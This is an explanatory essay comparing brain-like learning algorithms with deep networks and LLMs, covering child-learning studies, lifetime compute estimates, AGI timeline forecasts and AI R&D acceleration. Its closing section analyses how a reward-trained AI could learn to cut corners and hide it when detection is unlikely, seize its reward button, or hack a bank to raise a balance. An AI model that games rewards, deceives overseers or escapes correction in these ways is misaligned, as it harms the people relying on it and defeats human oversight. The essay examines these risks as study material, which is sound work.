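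Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, went further and used the language that particular children heard. They trained models on transcripts of videos that recorded the daily lives of children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 families. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each of these tests:

| Training text | Grammar | Applying known properties to new concepts | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
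| One family (average), 142,000 tokens | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| The largest family, 726,000 tokens | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families, 2.8 million tokens | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The low scores are not surprising, because the recordings caught only a small part of what each child heard, but the contrast between the columns is more useful. The models improved at grammar, which is in the text itself, as the amount of text grew. A parent who says "careful, it's hot" rarely explains what heat does, because the child can feel it. Much of the apparent gap may therefore come from what transcripts leave out.

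In-context learning, the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, gives a rough measure of how much more data deep networks may need than brains. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words could not do this reliably, and they cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times the language a person meets by age 18, a substantial gap but much smaller than 50,000 times. This range covers only the data needed for the circuits to appear, and a full range of adult abilities could require much more.

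### Children get better at learning

Frank's study suggests that children become more efficient at learning words as they grow. It used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word rise in proportion to age raised to the power κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1. His estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

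Suppose a child of 18 months has a 1 in 100 chance of saying a particular word. At 27 months, the child is 1.5 times as old. A κ of 1 would raise the chance only to about 1.5 per cent. A κ of 10.6 multiplies the odds by 1.5^10.6, or about 74, which raises the chance to about 43 per cent.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed close to 1. This is good evidence of a difference between children and these models, but it fits poorly with the idea that babies start with a far superior algorithm, because much of the children's advantage appears only after years of growth and experience. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times.

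Frank suggests that children's word learning speeds up because their brains are maturing, because the words they know help to explain new ones, or both. Children also get better at speaking, and parents' reports can't separate this from learning what words mean. Frank's models had no objects or people to connect with the words, so the study doesn't show whether a network with a child's full experience would speed up too.

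### Games without familiar cues

Experiments with games can separate prior knowledge from the ability to learn. Dubey and colleagues (2018) altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer rely on what they already knew. They hid keys and monsters behind plain blocks, disguised the ladders, and made similar objects look different. When they hid all the main visual cues at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of less than two. Many players explored almost at random and resorted to memorising what had worked.

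A learning program tested on a smaller, related game was largely unaffected when the objects lost their familiar appearance, because it had started with no information about what a ladder is for. Prior knowledge accounts for much of people's speed. But even in the hardest version, people knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something, so the experiment couldn't measure how fast a person would learn with no prior knowledge.

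Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program concepts of objects, agents, physics and goals, which people already have when they start a new game. The program worked out the rules of each game by Bayesian inference and planned by simulating what would happen next. It learned 90 Atari-style games about as quickly as people did.

The program's success could be due to the concepts it was given or to its unusual algorithm, which was not a deep network. The result therefore doesn't prove, as some people think, that human efficiency comes from prior knowledge and not from the learning algorithm. The same ambiguity applies to the Recursive Cortical Network, which needed relatively little data to read distorted text. A clearer test would give the same concepts to an ordinary deep network.

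### What current agents can do

Deep networks can also learn quickly without human concepts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built EfficientZero V2, which learns a model that predicts the results of its moves, tries promising moves in the model before making them, and returns to old experience as the model improves. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did well when points came often and badly when it had to explore for a long time without scoring. In *Private Eye* it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000.

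Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It practised entirely inside its own model of the game. Earlier programs did worse with 100 times as much data.

Byrnes would count this imagined practice as part of what the program needed. He compares it to AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. Imagined attempts matter when judging whether the cortex has a better algorithm, because no person rehearses millions of games, though only real attempts matter for a robot that can break things.

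LLMs have made the most striking recent progress. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come with no instructions, so a player has to discover even the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. *Schema* (2026) explains that the score carries a quadratic penalty for using more actions than a person playing for the first time, so an agent that needs twice as many gets about a quarter of the credit.

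ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its own notes. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72.

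The best LLMs can therefore learn at least some new tasks from less experience than people need. The score doesn't count the reasoning a model does between moves, and developers may have trained their models on similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with its earlier puzzles. Even so, the result greatly weakens the claim that deep networks are always slow learners. The remaining gap is mostly in how much data a network needs before it can learn this quickly, and whether it keeps what it learns.

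### Algorithm, evolution or training method

One explanation for the remaining gap, which Byrnes favours, is that the cortex has a different and better algorithm. He argues that brains seem unlike very large LLMs because they keep learning throughout life, plan with models of the world, and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. Gwern objects that no learning rule proposed for the brain clearly beats backpropagation. He adds that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, with no sign of a special invention. But a better algorithm could be much older than humans, so his second point is weak evidence against Byrnes's explanation.

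Experiments with chicks are better evidence against brains having a superior learning algorithm, at least for vision. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) compared newborn chicks raised in a virtual world containing a single object with vision transformers trained on simulated views of that world. Like the chicks, the transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles. The comparison is unusually fair because both learners had the same visual experience. However, birds don't have a six-layered neocortex, and recognising one object is a small part of intelligence.

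The second explanation is evolution, which some people compare to an LLM's pretraining. The genome is far too small to hold a leading model's weights, so evolution must have supplied something more compact, such as a good wiring plan, a timetable for development or a set of rewards. Marblestone emphasises the rewards, while Byrnes doubts that they explain much of the gap.

Short rules can speed up later learning as well as encode a skill. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of abstract patterns, with no words, that simple random rules had generated on a grid. This helped the model more than first training it on ten times as much web text, but it sped up later learning from ordinary text by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.6.

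Gwern proposes a third explanation, that the brain learns in much the same way as a deep network but with far more connections and different settings. In a method he calls "catapulting", a developer would train a network of perhaps 100 trillion weights on only about 100 million carefully chosen, varied words. The weight changes would repeatedly grow very large and then shrink. The large changes are meant to push the network out of solutions that rely on memorising, and the small ones let it settle into a more general solution.

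Gwern thinks childhood may work like grokking, in which a small network first memorises its arithmetic exercises and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes learns the general rule and gets the new ones right. A similar process in childhood would explain why people develop slowly and forget most of what they see but generalise well.

The proposal is ingenious but entirely speculative. Language and social life may not have a short, exact rule to discover, as arithmetic does. Gwern also expects a catapulted network to look like a failure for most of its training, so a supporter could always say that a disappointing run stopped too early. His smaller test partly avoids this problem. Researchers would train modest networks on arithmetic and check whether errors on the hardest problems fall at a faster rate as data increases. If no schedule changes that rate,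 there would be little reason to build the giant version.

### An experiment that could separate them

The best test would give every learner the same experience, such as several years of video, sound and touch recorded from children, along with a simulated world to act in. Researchers would then separately vary the learning rule, the starting structure, and the network's size and training schedule, and measure how much experience each version needs to reach the same ability.

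If a new learning rule cut the data needed a hundredfold in networks of the same size and starting structure, the cortex's advantage would probably lie in its algorithm. If backpropagation did as well when given a genome-sized set of wiring rules and rewards, evolution would be the better explanation. If a standard network needed only more weights and a different training schedule to catch up, Gwern would be right. The final tests should include subjects that evolution could not have prepared the brain for, such as a new programming language, because inborn knowledge of faces or falling objects would not help with them.

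A combination might also be necessary. For example, a better learning rule might work only with the right rewards, and an experiment that changed one thing at a time would miss this.

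## Computation, dates and speed of arrival

A machine that learned from as little experience as a person does might also need only as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. Training it would then take little computation by the standards of today's AI, and its arrival date would depend mostly on when somebody found the algorithm.

### One lifetime of computation

Ajeya Cotra estimated this amount in a 2020 draft report on when AI would transform the world. The estimate is known as the lifetime anchor. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, sets out the calculation:

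- Speed of a brain: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the middle estimate in a report by Joe Carlsmith.
- Time to grow up: 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds.
- Total: 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 30 years are years of experience, so a machine running at ten times human speed would finish them in three. In 2019 this much computation cost about $10 million. DeepMind had already used a tenth as much computation to train AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II.

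Cotra thought a machine would probably need more computation than a brain does, partly because deep networks need far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. She therefore multiplied the total by a factor centred on 1,000, raising it to 10²⁷ FLOP. She also compared human technology with its natural counterparts. The artificial versions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

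Even with this adjustment, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. It implied that companies might already have been able to train a world-changing AI for $30 million to $1 billion, but none had. It also seemed to require a network much more efficient than a brain, trained on tasks that each last only seconds. She doubted that engineers would improve on evolution by so much, or that such short tasks would teach the abilities that matter.

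Byrnes rejects both the multiplier and the low weight, based on assumptions that he adopts for the sake of argument but doesn't fully believe. He assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from a deep network, that people can understand this algorithm but nobody does yet, and that somebody will find it before AGI arrives by another route. If so, we can't infer how much data the new algorithm would need from how much deep networks need. Rich companies' failure to build such an AI isn't evidence against it either, because they couldn't run an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

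He also thinks the comparison with natural objects counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted neurons and synapses into computer operations. On the hardware Byrnes had in mind, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 200 kilowatts, far more than a brain uses. Multiplying by another 1,000 would raise that to 200 megawatts for the same calculation.

Byrnes himself guesses that the factor will be far below 1 after engineers have spent a few years improving the program. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take much longer if it simulated every transistor in a pocket calculator to get the answer. Simulating neurons to run a learning algorithm would be wasteful in the same way if programmers knew what the neurons were computing.

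The point about double counting is right for hardware. But Cotra's factor also allowed for engineers' learning algorithms being worse than the brain's, and Byrnes assumes they won't be. Anyone who doubts that assumption still has a reason to multiply by such a factor.

### From insight to industrial use

On the same assumptions, Byrnes thought it "plausible" that well-tested systems would be training on an industrial scale less than ten years after people understood the algorithm, and also plausible that training one would cost less than $10 million. By plausible he meant a probability above 25 per cent, so he could have thought each claim more likely false than true. If the two claims were independent and each had a probability of exactly 25 per cent, the probability that both were true would be one in 16.

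His ten years cover both engineering and training. Deep learning took about seven years to get from its breakthrough on ImageNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion weights, in 2019. A new algorithm could draw on much of the hardware, expertise and investment that deep learning had to build up, so he guessed that the engineering would take three to six years.

Byrnes allowed less than five years for training. AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP took 14 days, so 10²⁴ FLOP at the same rate would take 140 days. The machine would process nearly 80 seconds of experience in every second of real time. Byrnes thought one or two full training runs might be enough, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after working out its settings on smaller models.

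This schedule would fail if the chips spent most of their time waiting for one another. An estimate based on how much the brain's neurons communicate suggested that the best supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite run a brain in real time. If so, growing up would take decades. Byrnes answers that most of the brain's connections are short, so if 400 chips each handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres across, only about a thousandth of the traffic would pass between chips. He warns that he isn't an expert on this. A commenter on a later essay passed on, without checking it, a much less favourable estimate from OpenAI's model o3 that matching the brain's signalling would take 5,000 graphics cards.

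Development could also take longer if the machine needs tens of thousands of hours handling real objects and talking to people, because nobody can speed up those interactions. Byrnes considers this highly unlikely. People who grew up in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, and he expects a machine trained on videos, books and simulations to adapt just as quickly to the real world.

The price has since fallen, which helps his case. In 2025, a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put the cost of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $670,000, and the $1 billion that Astera has committed to brain-inspired AI would pay for roughly 1,500 lifetimes. Nearly all serious laboratories could now afford one training run, but the cost of discovering which algorithm to run is much harder to estimate.

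### The training runs of 2026

Developers of LLMs passed 10²⁴ FLOP years ago. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, probably mostly in 2022. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which records how well successive Claude models predicted text before further training. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows text prediction, and that many of the models used considerably less.

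Outside estimates had generally been too high. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* had estimated that one 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov used a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5, the other model in that family.

| Computation | FLOP | Human lifetimes |
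|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| Lifetime anchor | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4, 2022 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 100 |
| Lifetime anchor with Cotra's multiplier | 10²⁷ | 1,000 |
| Nesov's earlier estimate for Mythos 5 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,300 |

GPT-4 had 20 lifetimes of computation and was not an AGI, so Cotra was right that deep networks of that period needed a large multiplier. The same figures also support Byrnes's point that if a cortical algorithm needs about 10²⁴ FLOP, the hardware to train it has existed for years and only the algorithm is missing. Forecasters call this a hardware overhang, because the world already has far more computing power than the new method would need. With such an algorithm, a company that can afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could instead train 100 machines for a lifetime each.

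The comparison is rough because the lifetime total is only as accurate as Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed. If the true figure were 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the lifetime total would be as high as the upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models.

### Four forecasts from 2025

Byrnes made much bolder predictions in *Foom & Doom 1* about how much computation brain-like AGI will need, how much research will separate the first impressive version from superintelligence, how long that research will take, and when AGI will arrive. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He gives different reasons for each prediction, so one can be right while the others are wrong.

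He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could both run a human-level AGI at human speed and train it from scratch. He also says the training would take 1,000 times less computation than developers used for LLMs in 2022. That would be 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a fiftieth of the lifetime anchor. A card that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take 2 × 10⁷ seconds, nearly eight months. Ten data-centre chips, each running at that rate, would take 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he thinks a developer would need.

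He bases this number largely on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs. He adds that different algorithms can turn computation into ability at different rates, as researchers found in 2020 when they compared transformers with LSTMs, but that comparison gives no reason to expect a thousandfold gap. This prediction has the least public evidence of the four.

Byrnes estimates that the remaining research will take 0 to 30 person-years, counting from when the new method is clearly relevant to AGI, for example because it helps with AI research in ways that LLMs can't. The estimate excludes the decades spent reaching that point. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for LLM-based AI, the same stretch of research takes millions of person-years.

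He expects so little work to remain because a brain-like system would have to develop its abilities itself, as AlphaZero did in board games, and whatever got it to human level could take it further. An LLM starts by imitating human text, which quickly gives it something like human knowledge but, he argues, makes it hard to go beyond that. Once a brain-like system reached human level, developers could add neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and combine what the copies learned. If they got stuck, they could search some 100,000 papers about the brain for the missing trick.

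The prediction of 0 to 2 years follows from the small amount of research and the short training runs. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. At the low end, a single training run might pass both thresholds in the same week. Byrnes thinks developers who deliberately slowed down could extend this by months, but not years.

Byrnes's case for fast progress doesn't depend on AI improving itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of progress as the effort applied to improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. People who expect LLMs to take off quickly usually think effort will grow faster than difficulty. Byrnes thinks difficulty will be low once researchers have the right method, so ordinary effort will be enough for fast progress.

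His date for AGI, "probably 5 to 25 years" from June 2025, or roughly 2030 to 2050, depends very little on computation. He defends the early end by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. He defends the late end with examples of ideas that took a surprisingly long time to find. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years because of where the research now stands. These are reasons for uncertainty, and he presents the range that way. Even if he is right that a gaming card would provide enough computation, the necessary insight could still be 40 years away.

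### How long the improvements might continue

The development of LLMs is a reason to doubt the 30 person-year estimate. The core method for training them would fit in a short guide, yet thousands of people have spent years making it more efficient. A cortical algorithm might need just as much refinement.

In July 2026 Byrnes added a reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that refers to a later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*. He thinks the common belief that a long series of algorithmic improvements has made LLMs many orders of magnitude more efficient is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to peculiarities of LLMs that brain-like AGI wouldn't share, particularly their reliance on data and computation.

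A September experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), supports part of this. It combined each year's published training recipes with each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models, including changes to the network's design and the way it learns, had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, and more than half of that, in orders of magnitude, comes from choosing and cleaning text. A system that learned from an ordinary childhood might benefit little from better-chosen text.

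However, the largest models in the experiment used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Some algorithmic improvements hardly help small models but greatly help large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one change makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Patel and Han may therefore have underestimated what better models contribute at the sizes companies train.

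Even a 3.7-fold gain from the models matters here, because it took the field six years and most of the people who produced it were working on a method they already understood. In his reply, Byrnes explains why a cortical algorithm might not need a better collection of text, but not why its first working version should be close to its best.

### Whether a weaker version would come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued that a technology as valuable as AGI will improve step by step, because people have strong reasons to build and sell the weaker versions. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare when the possible profits are enormous, but he offers a few examples, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. His main reply is that the cortex proves that an undiscovered, very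 powerful learning algorithm exists.

That answer shows that there is something to find, but not that people will find all of it at once. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will run a less efficient version of the same method on a huge cluster. The commenter expects that version to automate large parts of AI research more than a year earlier.

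Byrnes's own numbers strengthen this objection. If the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10²² FLOP, a version 5,000 times less efficient would need 10²⁶, which is within reach of the companies that now train LLMs. A version that runs on a gaming card could arrive without warning only if the cruder versions hardly worked, or if their inventors couldn't get access to a large computer.

Byrnes thinks researchers would make the method efficient and scale it up early, while it still seemed irrelevant. Nobody would wait a year for a training run that a few months of programming could shorten to weeks. He also expects a cortical algorithm missing an essential part to do nothing that LLMs can't already do.

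Another commenter replied that evolution builds things in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should still be useful, though it might be very expensive or only as capable as an unskilled person. But engineers don't have to discover the parts in the order that evolution did. As a third commenter pointed out, engineers developed the modern steam engine gradually, yet someone copying a finished engine piece by piece might see nothing move until they added the last piece.

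This is a good argument that a jump is possible, but a weaker reason to expect one, because researchers testing a brain-like system could fill a gap with an existing technique. The commenter who expected a gradual rise similarly suggested that developers would combine the new method with LLMs and have it imitate human text on a large scale. The combination would become useful sooner than the new method alone, making the rise smoother.

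Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. An LLM that often sees a phrase in a certain context learns to produce it there, whereas a person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means. Giving a person the LLM's habit would probably hinder their understanding. He also expects little from adding components modeled on parts of the brain to LLMs, because he thinks the cortex is the part that matters and engineers already use most of the brain's other tricks.

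LLMs no longer fit the sharp contrast between imitation and learning from scratch, though. Faisal reports that GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, although these three OpenAI models predict text almost equally well. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, so developers have already combined imitation with another way of learning and got better results than from imitation alone. I think this is decent evidence that they would try the same with a cortical algorithm.

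Board games suggest how much more computation strongly superhuman AI might need. AlphaGo Zero improved by roughly two to four standard deviations, measured against human players, for every tenfold increase in computation. The same commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, about 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI that matches top human experts more generally, the commenter expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. The same improvement would then take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 38,000 times as much. Starting from 2 × 10²² FLOP, that comes to nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be too much for a gaming card but feasible for a large company.

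### Whether total computation decides everything

Some forecasters think the search for a special algorithm is beside the point. Their "cumulative optimization power" model holds that any reasonably flexible and efficient learner, biological or artificial, is about as capable as its total computation allows:

P = C × T,

where C is the computation in each cycle and T is the number of cycles in a lifetime or a training run. The model puts a honey bee at about 10¹⁷ operations, a raven at 2 × 10²², GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and a person at 10²⁵. In 2022 it led to a forecast of a 75 per cent chance of AGI by 2032, on the grounds that many research groups would soon be able to afford a human brain's worth of computation.

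If the model is right, Byrnes's gaming card would produce something about as clever as a raven. He replies that existing curves give no information about a very different algorithm. The model fits animals and machines across such a wide range that a thousandfold error for one of them would barely affect the overall fit. The brains in the comparison also all evolved, so they can't show what happens when engineers change the algorithm.

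Recent progress counts against the strictest version of the view that computing power determines when AGI arrives. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause of the company's faster progress. Better methods can evidently matter a great deal even when training runs hardly grow. That doesn't make a thousandfold improvement likely, but it means nobody can predict the date of AGI from growth in computing power alone.

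### Why a new paradigm need not be far off

People who think LLMs will never reach AGI often conclude that it must be a long way off. Scott Alexander disputed this in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a wait has already gone on for *a* years, the chance that it ends within the next *r* years is

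r / (a + r).

The transformer was nine years old, so the chance of an equally important advance reaches 25 per cent after three more years, since 3 / (9 + 3) = 0.25, and 50 per cent after nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five years and 50 per cent after 16. Even someone who is sure that AGI needs such an advance should therefore take seriously the possibility that it comes around 2030.

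Alexander expects little delay afterwards. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. He also thinks companies will ignore new paradigms while LLMs still improve with size. If LLMs stopped improving, the companies would try existing alternatives, and progress would resume where it left off.

His conclusion is sound, but the dates depend heavily on which waiting period goes into the formula. Mountcastle proposed a common cortical operation in 1978, and researchers still haven't agreed on what it is. Applied to those 48 years, the same formula gives a 25 per cent chance of success by 2042 and 50 per cent by 2074. Alexander's figures are appropriate if any large advance in AI would be enough for AGI, but if AGI requires the cortex's own algorithm, one should expect a longer wait, unless the new money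 and AI assistance have sped up the search.

### If LLMs reach AGI first

Byrnes believes that LLMs will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. Even AGI, by his standard, should be able to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. His estimate of 5 to 25 years assumes that LLMs fall short.

The evidence available in late 2026 makes that world less likely than it looked when he wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

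METR examined Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Across that range, ten years of progress at the old rate would take 3.3 to 7.7 years. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help, less than a year away.

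There are good reasons to be cautious about that extrapolation. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program can grade, and founding a company isn't one of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised METR as concluding that AI on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training (reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Three weeks later Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*).

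If LLM-based systems reach AGI first, the cortical algorithm will not determine when AGI arrives. It could still matter afterwards as a cheaper or better design, and AI systems doing research might find it. They could speed up the programming and testing of candidate algorithms far more easily than animal experiments, which would still take as long as the animals need to learn.

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years would become less informative as LLMs improve. He starts the count when a new method does something impressive that existing AI can't. If existing AI is already near superintelligence, the new method would have to be nearly superintelligent to do that, so very little work would remain by definition. The method could have improved gradually for years before then without attracting notice.

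An efficient algorithm could still cause a jump in such a world, because companies would already own enormous data centres. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses enough computation to train 5,000 systems at Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP each. But that world would already be full of capable AI, whereas Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like that of 2025.

### Which assumptions change the forecast

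The cortical route could bring AGI forward but can't delay it, since developers don't have to wait for it if LLMs succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it has a 20 per cent chance of producing AGI within ten years, independently of what happens to LLMs. If LLMs have a 60 per cent chance, the two routes together have a chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68 per cent, so the cortical route adds 8 percentage points. If LLMs have only a 10 per cent chance, the total is 28 per cent and the cortical route adds 18 points. A sceptic about LLMs therefore has more reason to watch research on the cortex than an enthusiast does.

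| Assumption | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| LLM-based systems can reach AGI | Shortens it, and the cortex may not affect the date |
| AI systems can find a cortical algorithm themselves | Shortens the wait for the algorithm |
| Existing data centres are large enough to train it | Shortens the wait between discovery and use |
| AGI requires the cortex's own algorithm | Lengthens it, since nobody can date the discovery |
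| The cortex runs many different algorithms | Lengthens it, since engineers must find and combine them |
| Training requires years of real-time experience | Lengthens it, however fast the chips are |
| Little research separates the first impressive version from superintelligence | Makes the arrival more sudden without changing when it begins |
| Early versions work when combined with LLMs | Makes the arrival more gradual, and perhaps earlier |

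Byrnes's gaming card belongs partly in both groups. Cheap training would let many more people experiment, which might lead to the discovery slightly sooner. But cheap training would have its main effect after the discovery, when thousands of teams could afford to train the resulting system.

Given his assumptions, 2030 to 2050 is a reasonable range for the discovery, though nobody knows how to predict its date. The case for superintelligence within two years of the first impressive results is much weaker, because it assumes that the cortical algorithm takes little compute to run, is nearly complete when it first works, and is hard to improve by adding existing methods. Slower progress over several years, on large computers, fits the history of both Go programs and LLMs better.

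## How a cortex-like AI would behave and who could control it

The aims of a brain-like AGI would depend mainly on the rewards its designers attached to the learning algorithm. AlphaZero learns to win at chess when winning earns a reward. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes points out that with a different reward the same program would learn suicide chess, where the object is to lose.

### A learner and its drives

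In *Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which contains the cortex and the other parts he believes learn from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Steering Subsystem runs reactions that genes can specify directly, such as goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a person's might reward gaining status, so similar learning algorithms would produce very different animals.

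Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Genes can't specify which neurons in the visual cortex will come to represent a hawk, so they can't wire those neurons to a circuit for running away. This is why a mouse needs the separate bird detector in its brainstem. The drawback is that the steering parts have no direct access to what the cortex has learned, including concepts such as debt or soy sauce that the brainstem doesn't represent.

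Brain cell atlases fit this division. They show the greatest variety of cell types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where many small circuits would each need their own design. But Marblestone notes in an Asterisk essay that the steering parts can also change somewhat with experience, so the boundary isn't perfectly sharp.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to have the same division, in a form that engineers call model-based reinforcement learning:

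- A world-model predicts what will happen.
- A planner proposes actions.
- A critic estimates how much reward each plan will bring.
- A reward function, written by programmers, scores what actually happens.

The system carries out the plan that the critic rates highest, then uses the actual reward to correct the critic. It "wants" something in the sense that its critic gives high ratings to plans that lead to it.

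Someone who reimplemented only the cortex would have to choose the rewards. Some drives, such as curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to speech, may be necessary for intelligence. Byrnes doubts that intelligence needs drives such as sympathy and guilt, because some sociopaths are highly capable without the usual set of social drives. This is good evidence that an intelligent system could lack normal human kindness, but weaker evidence that it could have no social drives at all, since Byrnes thinks even sociopaths have some.

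Designers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a bank balance. Such a drive takes a line or two of code, whereas nobody knows how to program sympathy. Byrnes therefore expects developers to start with curiosity and whatever drive makes the system useful, and leave sympathy for later. The bank-balance drive would work well while the system was weak. A more capable system might discover that borrowing money, or breaking into the bank's computers, raised the balance faster.

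### From a reward for approval to a learned goal

One remedy is to reward the system when people approve of its behaviour. Suppose a programmer presses a reward button whenever she sees a household robot following the rules. The robot's critic gradually learns to rate following the rules more highly, but also anything else that predicts a press, such as the programmer looking at the robot. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes argues that the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, without caring about the rules themselves.

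Suppose an honest job earns 1 unit of reward. By cutting corners, the robot can appear to finish two jobs in the same time and earn 2 units, but it gets −5 if the programmer finds out. If the chance of discovery is c, cutting corners earns on average

2 × (1 − c) − 5 × c = 2 − 7c.

When the chance of discovery is 30 per cent, cutting corners brings the robot an average reward of −0.1, so it learns to be honest. If the chance falls to 5 per cent, the average reward rises to 1.65 and the robot learns to cheat. This can happen even if the programmer changes nothing, because the robot can lower the chance of discovery by getting better at hiding. A robot that understood the button might also plan to seize it, and by then it would be too late to correct the robot.

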